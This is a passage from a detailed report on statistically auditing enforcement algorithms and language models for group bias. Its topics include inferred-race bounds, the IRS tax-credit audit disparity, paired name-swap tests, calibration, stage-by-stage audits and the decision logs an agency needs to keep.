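Xin and colleagues recount how the US consumer finance regulator used such estimates in actions against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses about borrowers' race could support actions with such large consequences.

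### What goes wrong when probabilities become labels

An auditor might assign each person to the more likely group. This method would count Marta, who has a 57 percent probability of belonging to B, as a member of B. She does belong to B, but 43 of every 100 people with the same probability do not.

Assigning each person to their most likely group can distort even a simple count of each group's members. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, tested this method on Florida's voter register, in which voters report their own race. It overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging voters' probabilities of belonging to each group instead reduced these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

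Using averages doesn't make a comparison of selection rates accurate, however. In the city described earlier, 80 percent of people in the south belong to group B and 80 percent in the north belong to group A. The department checks 9 percent of B and 6 percent of A, a gap of 3 points. The auditor knows only where people live, and so assigns everyone in the south an 80 percent probability of belonging to B and everyone in the north a 20 percent probability.

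The result depends on why the rates differ. In the first column below, the department checks 10 percent of everyone in the south and 5 percent of everyone in the north, whatever their group. In the second, it checks 9 percent of group B and 6 percent of group A, wherever they live.

| | Checks depend on neighbourhood | Checks depend on group |
|---|---|---|
| Checked in the south | 10% | 8.4% |
| Checked in the north | 5% | 6.6% |
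| Gap using labels | 5.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Gap using weights | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap using regression | 8.3 points | 3.0 points |
| True gap | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

The label method assigns everyone in the south to B and everyone in the north to A. The weighting method counts each southerner as 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A. The regression method fits a line through the two regions' rates and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 1, where group membership is certain. In the second column, dividing the 1.8-point difference in rates by the 0.6 difference in probability gives the correct disparity of 3.0 points.

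Chasalow and colleagues show that when checks in an area depend on group but not on names, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m_A − m_B, where m_A and m_B are the shares of wrong labels among the people labelled A and B. Here that is 3 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 1.8. Wrong labels therefore shrink the gap in this case, but the first column shows that they can also inflate it. Xin and colleagues found the same two possibilities in North Carolina car insurance. Wrong labels blended the groups, which narrows gaps, but the labelling errors also varied with an area's racial mix and wealth, which can push the estimate either way.

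### Bounds on the true gap

In both columns of the table, the true gap is no smaller than the weighted estimate and no larger than the regression estimate. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, proved when this holds. In this report's notation, with q for the estimated probability that a person belongs to B and G equal to 1 for actual members,

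weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(D, G | q)] ÷ Var(G)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(D, q | G)] ÷ Var(q)

The covariance in the upper equation is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the agency selects actual members of B more often. The covariance in the lower equation is positive if, within a group, the agency selects people with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. When both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but the regression estimate is the lower limit. If the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction, and the true gap lies outside the range between them.

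The auditor needs evidence about those signs, usually from a smaller dataset that records group membership. The probabilities must also be accurate on average, so that about 57 of every 100 people with Marta's probability belong to B. The auditor can also calculate bounds without assuming anything about the signs, but Elzayn and colleagues found these bounds too wide to show even which racial group the IRS audited more often.

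Another method produces a single estimate but requires a stronger assumption, that names make no difference to the outcome once group and location are known. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies this method to US tax returns to study who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction. The assumption may be reasonable for a tax deduction, but it is riskier in an audit for selective enforcement, because a prejudiced caseworker may react to the name itself and single out the members of a group whose names sound most foreign.

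### Race and US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used their bounds to study about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. That gap is large given that the IRS audited about 0.5 percent of all returns.

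To check the signs of the covariances, Treasury economists matched taxpayers by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, which includes self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47 percent, or about 2.5 million people. Both covariances were positive, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Matched taxpayers may differ from unmatched ones, but the results were similar when the economists weighted the sample to resemble the whole country and when they used registers from six other states.

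Much of the disparity involved the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audited its claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But the IRS also audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as non-Black claimants, and in the main breakdown this difference accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the overall gap. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

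Software had selected most of the audited claimants without any human review, and it didn't receive anyone's race. To find out why the gap arose, Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and examined nearly line by line. They simulated different ways of selecting 1.45 percent of the returns in this sample that claimed the credit, close to the actual audit rate. Some simulations ranked returns by what the audits had found, which no agency could know in advance, and others ranked them by a model's predictions. Each ranking was based on either all underreported tax or only wrongly claimed credits.

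| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not simulated |
| All underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Wrongly claimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

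The choice of target reversed the disparity. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The largest wrong credit claims usually involved a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. The IRS's main selection program looks for wrongly claimed credits, and its results closely resemble those in the last row.

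Whether this was a double standard depends on what counts as the violation. If it is underpaid tax of any kind, the IRS was auditing Black claimants on weaker grounds, since a model aimed at total underpayment would have selected them for audit less often than others. If it is a wrong credit claim, differences in behaviour explain only part of the gap, because selection by actual credit errors produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, while the IRS's was almost 2.0. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details.

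Elzayn and colleagues also found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts. As with the bail study, comparing people by what they did differs from comparing them by how risky they looked beforehand. The simulations based on predictions come closer to testing thresholds.

Changing the target would make each audit more expensive. Auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns claiming the credit. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, though the IRS might have to audit fewer people while it trained more examiners.

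### The agency's response

In September 2023, the IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised to conduct far fewer postal audits of the tax credits and to change how it chose cases. The Treasury inspector general's report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, found that the division handling most of these audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before.

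Cutting credit audits reduces the overall disparity because these audits cause most of it. But if the IRS cuts them by the same proportion for everyone, Black claimants remain about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited. Only better selection can change that ratio. The IRS was testing two selection models, one of them aimed at business expenses, and it also introduced a new scoring model. The agency planned to estimate the race of the people audited once most cases had closed.

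GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that the IRS also counted an audit as finding an error when the taxpayer didn't answer its letter, and that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The IRS plans new audits partly from past results, so it may have been directing them at people who don't answer letters, as Marta's department does. Some of the program's risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open, and its latest progress notes are from January 2025.

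The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity recommended that the IRS collect data on race. Its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says the IRS had observed its algorithm selecting Black taxpayers for audit more often "even though there was no difference in underlying risk". That would be a double standard in the strict sense, but the report doesn't give the figures behind the statement. The committee also couldn't tell from the available data whether the new selection methods would work.

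Since then, pressure to audit low earners has grown. The rate of improper payments on refundable tax credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. Staff cuts add to the pressure. At a Brookings (2026) event, a former IRS official recalled that earlier budget cuts had shifted audits towards people on lower incomes, because those audits are easier and the agency can do them by post. The IRS's enforcement arm lost about 5,000 employees going into 2026 and expected to lose as many again, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that by September, audits were concentrated on those two groups. This isn't direct evidence about race, but the same pattern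 produced the original disparity.

### Religious groups

Few countries publish tables of surnames by religion. Chasalow and colleagues instead ask a language model to list typical names for each group. On their own, these lists are misleading. The list of Asian surnames included Lee, for instance, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The researchers therefore combine the lists with information about where each group lives.

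Suppose a certain family of surnames belongs to 3 percent of residents in a district where group B makes up 10 percent of the population, and to 11 percent in a district where B makes up half. If x and y are the shares of A and B with such names, and the shares are the same in both districts, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.03 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.11

The solution is x = 0.01 and y = 0.21, so these names are 21 times as common in group B. Real applications use many districts and groups. Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on Lebanon's voter register, which records each person's religious sect, and obtained accurate probabilities.

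### Political groups

Political affiliation is harder to measure, because names and addresses are weaker clues to people's views and those views can change. In US states where voters register with a party, an auditor can link the register to the agency's cases. That leaves out people who don't register or who choose no party, and a registration may be decades old. Donation records are more recent, but they cover only people who gave enough to be named, and donors tend to be richer than a party's other supporters. If a tax office audits rich people more often, a party with many wealthy donors could look like a target when it isn't one, so the auditor would have to compare donors with similar incomes and tax affairs.

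The auditor has to infer the political leaning of charities, campaign groups and other organisations from their stated purpose. Auditors may need to do this more often. Crowell & Moring's *How Changes at the IRS Will Affect Tax Controversy in 2026* predicts more enforcement against tax-exempt organisations, because the Trump administration has said it wants to revoke some of their exemptions.

When a group is small, even a low rate of labelling errors can hide most of a disparity. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 organisations oppose a government policy, and the tax office audits 6 percent of them and 2 percent of the others. A language model reads every mission statement and correctly labels 90 percent of the opponents, but also mislabels 5 percent of the rest as opponents. It then labels 3,350 organisations as opponents, but only 900 of them are. The audit rate for the labelled organisations is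 about 3.1 percent, so the measured gap is about 1 percentage point instead of 4. People should check a random sample of the labels, without knowing which organisations the tax office audited, so that investigators can estimate the error rates and correct for them.

How the auditor defines the groups matters as much as how accurately cases are assigned to them. The auditor should choose the definition in advance, like the other choices in a test, and match it to whatever the agency may be reacting to. An agency that dislikes environmental campaigns might treat a conservative landowners' group and a left-wing group alike if both oppose a pipeline, and a comparison by party would miss this.

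### When the audit list becomes a target list

A file that links names to race, religion or politics is useful to anyone who wants to single people out on those grounds. For example, an auditor checking whether the National Endowment for the Humanities disfavoured DEI-related projects would need almost the same list that DOGE made with ChatGPT's help and used to cancel grants. The IRS has also used lists of political search terms to select cases.

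An auditor who gives an agency a file of its critics can't control what happens to the file next, which is more dangerous when the agency's independence is in doubt. Williamson and Chen (2026), in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, argue that taxpayer privacy protections have eroded and that tax administration is becoming politicised.

Storing probabilities instead of labels does little to protect people from being targeted, since anyone with the file can sort it and select those with the highest probabilities. In the US tax study, 4.4 percent of taxpayers had at least a 90 percent estimated probability of being Black. Selecting everyone at or above that threshold would produce a list of about 6.5 million tax returns. Some people on the list would not be Black, and the targeting could harm them too.

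It is safer if no one person holds the group data, the names and the agency's decisions together. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the names and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. They matched the voter records in a separate, restricted system and excluded information about voting and party from every analysis. This protected taxpayers but meant the study could not test for political bias. An audit of political bias would need the party data, so an independent body such as a statistics office should do the matching, release only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals, and destroy the linked file afterwards. Legal limits on holding sensitive data may rule out even this arrangement.

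## Testing the software directly

An auditor can give software the same case twice with one detail changed, whereas nobody can repeat a traffic stop with a different driver. Any difference in the software's result must come from that detail or from randomness in the software. This method, called a paired test, descends from a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts that racially suggestive names on the résumés substantially changed the callback rate.

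### Changing one detail and rerunning

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 real claims from members of group A and copies each one, giving the copy a name and country of birth typical of group B. The software then scores both versions.

| | Copy flagged | Copy not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 85 | 15 |
| Original not flagged | 40 | 860 |

The flag rate rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. The altered details must have caused the whole increase, so the auditor doesn't have to adjust for income or other factors. To judge whether the gap would recur in other claims, the auditor looks at the 55 claims whose result changed, of which 40 gained a flag and 15 lost one. If the alteration had no consistent effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 audits.

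Pairing also requires fewer cases. Detecting this gap with 80 percent power takes about 690 pairs. Using separate samples of real claimants would take about 2,500 claims per group, and the auditor would still have to show that the two groups were otherwise alike.

A paired test shows only whether the software reacts to the altered details. The software in Marta's department would pass because it never receives a name or a group, yet the department's threshold is 0.20 for group B and 0.30 for group A. Dividing group B's scores by 1.5 would make the thresholds equal, but the software would then fail the test, because changing a claimant's recorded group would change the score.

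### Tests of language models

Paired tests suit language models because the models read whole files, including names. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London council to make gender-swapped pairs of 617 care assessments, then had models summarise both versions. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender. Those by Google's Gemma described men's problems more bluntly. They used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. One man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 became "subsequent health complications" in the summary of the female version. Neither model made care decisions, but a care manager who relied on Gemma's summaries might give women less help. An enforcement summary could do similar harm by saying that one claimant "concealed"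 income and another "omitted" it.

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to rank the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. The calls in each pair differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. These details shifted the ranking when the call was ambiguous but mostly had no effect when the facts made its priority clear. Signs of Muslim identity had the largest effects, and some effects were the opposite of what stereotypes would predict. Gender mattered more in Mandarin, while race mattered more in English.

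Tests of immigration decisions also suggest that clear rules leave little room for bias. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) covers rules with a definite answer, such as whether an asylum seeker applied within 365 days. Emotional stories changed the outcome by only 0.8 percent on average and had no effect on six of the eight models. The study varied the applicants' stories rather than their group, so its support is indirect. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which did examine nationality, found that ChatGPT relied on stereotypes and preferred privileged groups.

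Models show more bias when questions are vague. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing software, researchers asked models which bank deposits "could be of foreign origin". The models picked out deposits linked to non-English personal names 74 percent of the time, on average 58 percentage points more often than those linked to English names. A more structured procedure reduced the gap to 33 points. An agency that asked a model to look for possible undeclared foreign income might get a list of people with foreign names.

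### Conflicting results from similar tests

Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models penalise or favour minorities, sometimes for the same model. To try to explain this, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for financial aid in several formats. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than white claimants, with no clear effect for Black claimants.

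Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the names, most models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different circumstances, which disguised the comparison, the average gap was $121.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models and didn't find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple testing. Black job applicants still received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points. Being listed first raised a person's ranking by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect of race or gender.

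A null result like this is useful only if the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by planting disparities of known size in the rankings. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less, the size in dispute. In hiring, further data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but they couldn't do so in lending or triage.

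The two studies used different models and materials, and Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in rankings. Both studies suggest that the average effect of a name is now small in these settings. They don't show that it's small for a particular agency's model, instructions and files, so the agency's own system needs testing.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Changing the name in a file leaves other features that can indicate group membership. California requires prosecutors to make initial charging decisions from police reports with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, found that a model could still predict the arrested person's race from these redacted reports. Removing locations and further physical details eliminated only 43.1 percent of the remaining signal.

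Locations can reveal race and also affect the software's results. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), seven language models rated the safety of Chicago neighbourhoods, and the effect of a neighbourhood's name on its rating correlated with the share of residents who were Black. A test that swapped residents' names but kept their addresses would miss this effect.

A name is also only one sign of group membership. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for advice. With GPT-5.2, some of these signals produced more favourable legal advice for Black users and others produced less favourable advice. An auditor who tested only names would have missed this inconsistency.

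Auditors can change more than the name, but the file soon becomes unrealistic. If a claimant's nationality changes from British to Somali, her schooling, work history and identity documents may no longer fit. If the auditor changes those too, the test no longer isolates nationality. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation they described. So his results don't cover the cases in which gender matters most.

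Artificially simple files can also hide a bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions to avoid bias reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. Real case files are therefore better test material, even though fewer of them can be altered convincingly.

### How many times to run each file

Testers need to run a conventional scoring model only once per file, because it returns the same score each time. A language model may recommend investigating a file in one run and not in the next. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

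The earlier formula for comparing two rates also gives the number of runs needed to test a single file. If a model recommends investigating Marta in 50 percent of runs under her own name and 60 percent under another, an auditor needs about 385 runs of each version to detect the difference. If the rates are 50 and 70 percent, about 90 runs of each are enough. Guey and colleagues used 30 runs of each version, with slightly different opening and closing phrases. Thirty runs are enough to detect a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, or about 35 percentage points for a yes-or-no answer near even odds. They could find smaller biases only by combining models or calls.

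To estimate the average effect over many files, it's better to add files than to repeat runs. With m files and k runs of each version, the standard error of the average effect is

√[ (τ² + 2σ²/k) ÷ m ]

where σ² is the variance between runs of the same file and τ is how much the effect of the name varies from file to file. The table assumes 4,000 runs in total, a 20 percent chance that any run recommends an investigation (so σ² = 0.16), and τ = 10 percentage points.

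| Files | Runs of each version | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 10 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 7.2 points |

Running a few files through the software 100 times each mostly measures the peculiarities of those files. Heavy repetition makes sense when the question is about one person, such as in an appeal.

### Checking scores within each group

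Paired tests don't require knowing who broke a rule, but they can't show whether a score is accurate. To test accuracy, an auditor can check whether people with the same score break the rules equally often in each group. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 20 percent of the people who score 20 percent have committed a violation, and likewise at every other score.

The figures below are what random checks in Marta's department might find, with 600 checks per group at each score.

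| Score | Violations in group A | Violations in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 120 (20%) | 80 (13%) |
| 0.30 | 180 (30%) | 120 (20%) |
| 0.45 | 270 (45%) | 180 (30%) |

The middle row shows the two thresholds that the single cut-off of 0.30 produces, and the bottom row shows that a cut-off of 0.45 for group B would remove the difference. The department might never notice the problem if it checked only the whole pool. If three-quarters of the people who score 0.30 are in group A, their combined violation rate is 27.5 percent, which looks close enough to 30 percent.

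A calibrated score can still be unfair. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 people with a true risk of 50 percent and 500 with a true risk of 10 percent. The model uses detailed income records to distinguish high-risk from low-risk people in A, but it has only a postcode for people in B and scores them all at 30 percent. The scores are calibrated in both groups. If the software flags everyone scored at or above 30 percent, it flags all 1,000 members of B, including the 500 low-risk ones, but only the 500 high-risk members of A. Comparing selection and hit rates would reveal this, since the software flags members of B twice as often and the hit rate is 30 percent in B and 50 percent in A.

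### Finding stand-in features

The simplest check for stand-in features is to test how well a separate model predicts group membership from the software's inputs, as Walia and colleagues did with police reports. If the model does no better than chance, stand-in features can't be causing a disparity. If it does better, the auditor still has to find out whether the software uses that information.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests a model by training a second model to predict group membership from explanations of the first model's scores. The explanations use Shapley values, which divide each score into contributions from the individual inputs. Suppose the first model adds 5 points to group B's typical score because of postcode and subtracts 5 because of family size. The groups' average scores are equal, but the contributions differ, so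 the second model can use them to tell the groups apart.

Success at this task is not enough to prove unequal treatment in enforcement, although Ferrara regards it as proof. In the earlier benchmark example, varying income was more common in group B, so its contribution to the scores would help predict group membership even if varying income were a valid sign of risk.

Another test fits two regressions to the software's scores. The first includes the suspect input, such as postcode risk, and accepted risk factors, and the second adds group membership. If adding group membership changes the coefficient on the suspect input, the original coefficient partly reflected group membership. Huang and Hooker flag an input if the change is statistically significant and exceeds 10 percent of the original coefficient, a threshold they describe as a matter of judgement.

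### Why the usual margins of error are wrong

The usual formulas for regression standard errors don't suit software that always returns the same score for the same inputs. The scores differ from the fitted line because the line is too simple to match the software's formula, and they would differ by the same amount if the auditor ran the same inputs again. In Huang and Hooker's study of 34 car insurers, the correct standard errors for the racial price gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so auditors can't fix the problem by always widening the margin of error.

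The comparison of two regressions has a larger error. The variance of the change in the coefficient is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

where φ is the coefficient before the auditor adds group membership and φ′ is the coefficient after. The usual method leaves out the last term, as if the two regressions used independent data. They use the same scores, so the coefficients rise and fall together, and the change between them is much less uncertain than either one. Including the term reduced the standard error by 92 percent on average. For one insurer, a 12.5 percent change went from 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance, to nearly 16. The changes were statistically significant for all 34 insurers, including the 18 that stayed below the 10 percent limit.

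If an auditor scores all 40,000 claims in Marta's department, the gap between the groups in that year's pool has no margin of error. The auditor needs a margin of error only to draw conclusions about other claims.

### Auditing each stage separately

A fair model can be part of an unfair process, so an auditor also needs to test what happens before and after the software runs. The overall ratio between two groups is the product of the ratios at each stage. The first two rows below repeat the earlier figures for Marta's department, and the third adds a decision to suspend the allowance.

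| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the claim | 1,200 of 30,000 (4%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 2.0 |
| Caseworker sends it on | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Investigator suspends the allowance | 240 of 600 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.5 |
| Whole process | 240 of 30,000 (0.8%) | 240 of 10,000 (2.4%) | 3.0 |

The software inflates group B's scores, so B's flagged claims include weaker cases. Caseworkers who judged each file on its merits would probably have dismissed more of them. Instead, the caseworkers override the software equally often for both groups, which makes them look even-handed. An auditor should therefore compare overrides in two ways. Comparing claims with the same score shows whether staff treat the groups differently when the software rates them the same. Comparing claims with the same estimated true risk shows whether staff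 correct the software's errors, pass them on or make them worse.

An agency can also test this stage by hiding the score from caseworkers in a random sample of flagged claims. If caseworkers dismiss 65 percent of group B's flags without the score and 50 percent with it, the score is influencing their decisions. Ugale argues that audits should examine how people use such tools as well as the model's accuracy.

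### The Barcelona employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process of shortlisting candidates at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The agency's analysts find candidates with a commercial search platform and then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered seven stages and about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

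Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An audit of final outcomes alone would have found nothing wrong. But analysts shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men for full-time jobs, and 7.4 percent of women and 9.5 percent of men for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000. There was no significant gap for the lowest-paid jobs.

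The data included no one aged 55 or over, though this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, which could explain the absence, but so could low registration or a step in preparing the data.

Galdón-Clavell couldn't determine whether the software or the staff caused the disparities, because nobody recorded which filters and keywords the analysts used or which candidates the platform left out, and the vendor didn't disclose how its matching worked. The data also lacked qualifications and work experience, so some of the gaps may have legitimate explanations. An audit's findings also depend on the year it covers. The overall gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

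### Rerunning live decisions

A system may behave differently when tested than in use. To check for this, testers can rerun the agency's past decisions on an archived copy of the version that made them and see whether the results match.

The auditor should choose the decisions after the agency hands over the archived copy, so that the agency can't prepare a version that works only for a known sample. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all decisions would not match. It's worth adding cases near the cut-off, where a small change to the system is most likely to alter the result.

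Past decisions can be reproduced only if the agency kept the inputs, the model and its settings, and even those may not be enough. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) reran identical models on identical records and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. At full precision, all 204,204 of one language model's decisions were the same on three processors. A common faster mode changed about 40 of them, and which ones changed depended on the processor. The differences were so few that they affected almost no audit results.

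Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. A second language model selected 45 percent of people in its original form and 54 percent when compressed. The gap between men's and women's selection rates was 5.7 percentage points in the original and 4.2 in the compressed version, so only the compressed version passed a test with a limit of 5. Zhang and Chu caution that this doesn't show the compressed version was fairer, because the difference could be due to sampling. But an agency could run the compressed version on live cases and give an auditor the full one under the same name.

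When a language model gives varying answers to the same file, the auditor has to compare totals. Suppose the auditor reruns 1,000 logged files 20 times each, and the results imply that the live system should have recommended about 210 investigations. The live total would rarely differ from that number by more than 26 by chance. If the log contains 290 recommendations, the archived system or its settings differ from what the agency used. The auditor should make this comparison for each group separately, since an excess for one group could offset a shortfall for another.

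Once the archived version reproduces the live decisions, the auditor can use the same files for paired tests. Each pair consists of a real case file with a known result and an altered copy, which the auditor runs through the version that decided the real case.

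## The records an agency must keep

An auditor can rerun Marta's case only if her department stored the inputs the software received in March. The statistical tests also need stored data. The robust outcome test, for instance, compares the groups' selection rates and hit rates, so an auditor needs a list of every case in the pool, which cases were selected, and the outcome of each check. Testing for a double standard near the cut-off also requires the scores and the cut-off itself. The data needed for all the tests make up the contents of a decision log, the stored record of what information the system and the staff had and what they did in each case.

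| Field | What it holds | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool snapshot | Every case the agency could have selected at that stage, including those it passed over | Selection rates, and so the benchmark test and the robust outcome test |
| Inputs as seen | The exact data or text the system received | Reruns, paired tests on real files, risk-adjusted regression |
| Model version | A label for the archived model and its settings | Reruns, comparisons before and after an update |
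| Instructions | The full text given to a language model, including examples and retrieved documents | Reruns of language models, any search for wording that singles out a group |
| Score | The system's output for every case, flagged or not | Calibration within groups, hit rates near the cut-off |
| Cut-off and staff capacity | The cut-off in force that day and the number of checks staff could do | Finding the borderline cases, separating a change of standard from a change in staffing |
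| Reason for referral | Whether a score, a rule, a tip, a lottery or a named official put the case forward | Stage-by-stage audits, finding cases that bypassed the software |
| Reviewer | A code for the person who decided, and how the case reached that person | Comparisons of strict and lenient caseworkers, or of offices |
| Override | Whether the reviewer dismissed or added a flag, and why | Checking whether staff correct the software's errors or add their own |
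| Action | What the agency did, and how thoroughly it searched | Comparisons of harshness, correcting hit rates for unequal searches |
| Outcome | What the check established, with "no reply" kept apart from "violation" | Every outcome test |
| Random check | Whether a lottery chose the case, and the case's chance of being chosen | Estimates of the violations the agency misses |

The table has no row for group membership because an agency should keep that information away from its caseworkers and software. The log only needs a case number that stays the same at every stage, so that an outside body can link each claim to the claimant's group. The log also needs little storage. At 100 kilobytes per claim, a year's log of Marta's 40,000 claims would fill 4 gigabytes, less than a mobile phone holds.

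An auditor may need even the fields that look redundant. For example, Marta has since given the department her new address. If the department keeps only her current file, an auditor who reruns the model in December will use a different address history and may get a different score.

The agency also has to record the cut-off that was in force each day. Suppose the department uses 0.27 on Mondays, when it has more investigators, and 0.33 on Fridays. If an auditor assumes a constant 0.30 and examines claims that scored just above it, the Monday claims will have been well over the actual cut-off, and the Friday claims will have been below it and not flagged.

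An outcome field must also record when a check found nothing. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes describes a finding by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) that a high percentage of the audits chosen by the IRS's current models end with no change to the tax owed. Calculating that percentage requires records of those audits as well as the successful ones.

If some cases are more likely than others to be selected for a random check, the agency must record each case's chance of selection, not just whether it was selected, because the auditor needs that chance to weight the results. The IRS has piloted AI models that help choose the sample for its National Research Program, the audits it uses to measure errors across all taxpayers. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, the agency had not finished documenting several elements of those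 models. If the undocumented elements affect a return's chance of selection, outsiders can't work out the right weights.

### Blanks in California's stop data

For California's police stop data, officers record many of the details only if they carry out a search, so Gaebler and Goel couldn't check the main assumption of their test. The data also omit the officers' race, so researchers can't compare how white, Black and Hispanic officers treat the same groups of drivers.

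More data of the same kind would not help, because which entries are blank depends on the decision under investigation. In the invented figures below, police stop 1,000 people from each group and search only those with visible evidence of a crime. They search everyone in group B who has such evidence, but let half of those in group A go without a search.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with visible evidence | 100 | 50 |
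| Searches | 50 | 50 |
| True search rate, given evidence | 50% | 100% |
| Stops recorded as having evidence | 50 | 50 |
| Search rate in the records, given evidence | 100% | 100% |

Officers noted the evidence only when they searched, so the 50 people in group A whom they let go look the same in the records as people with no evidence against them. A regression that adjusts for recorded evidence finds no difference in treatment. The robust outcome test also fails to detect the unequal treatment, because both groups have a search rate of 5 percent and, if the evidence is equally reliable, the same hit rate.

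The remedy is to collect the same fields for every case before anyone makes the decision. Otherwise, caseworkers in Marta's department might explain only the flags they send on and leave the dismissed ones blank, which would create the same gap. The department can prevent this by having its software require the field before anyone can dismiss or forward a flag. Answers entered after the decision are less reliable. In the Boston mortgage study, for example, lenders judged applicants' credit histories already knowing whom they had refused.

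### When there are only a few targets

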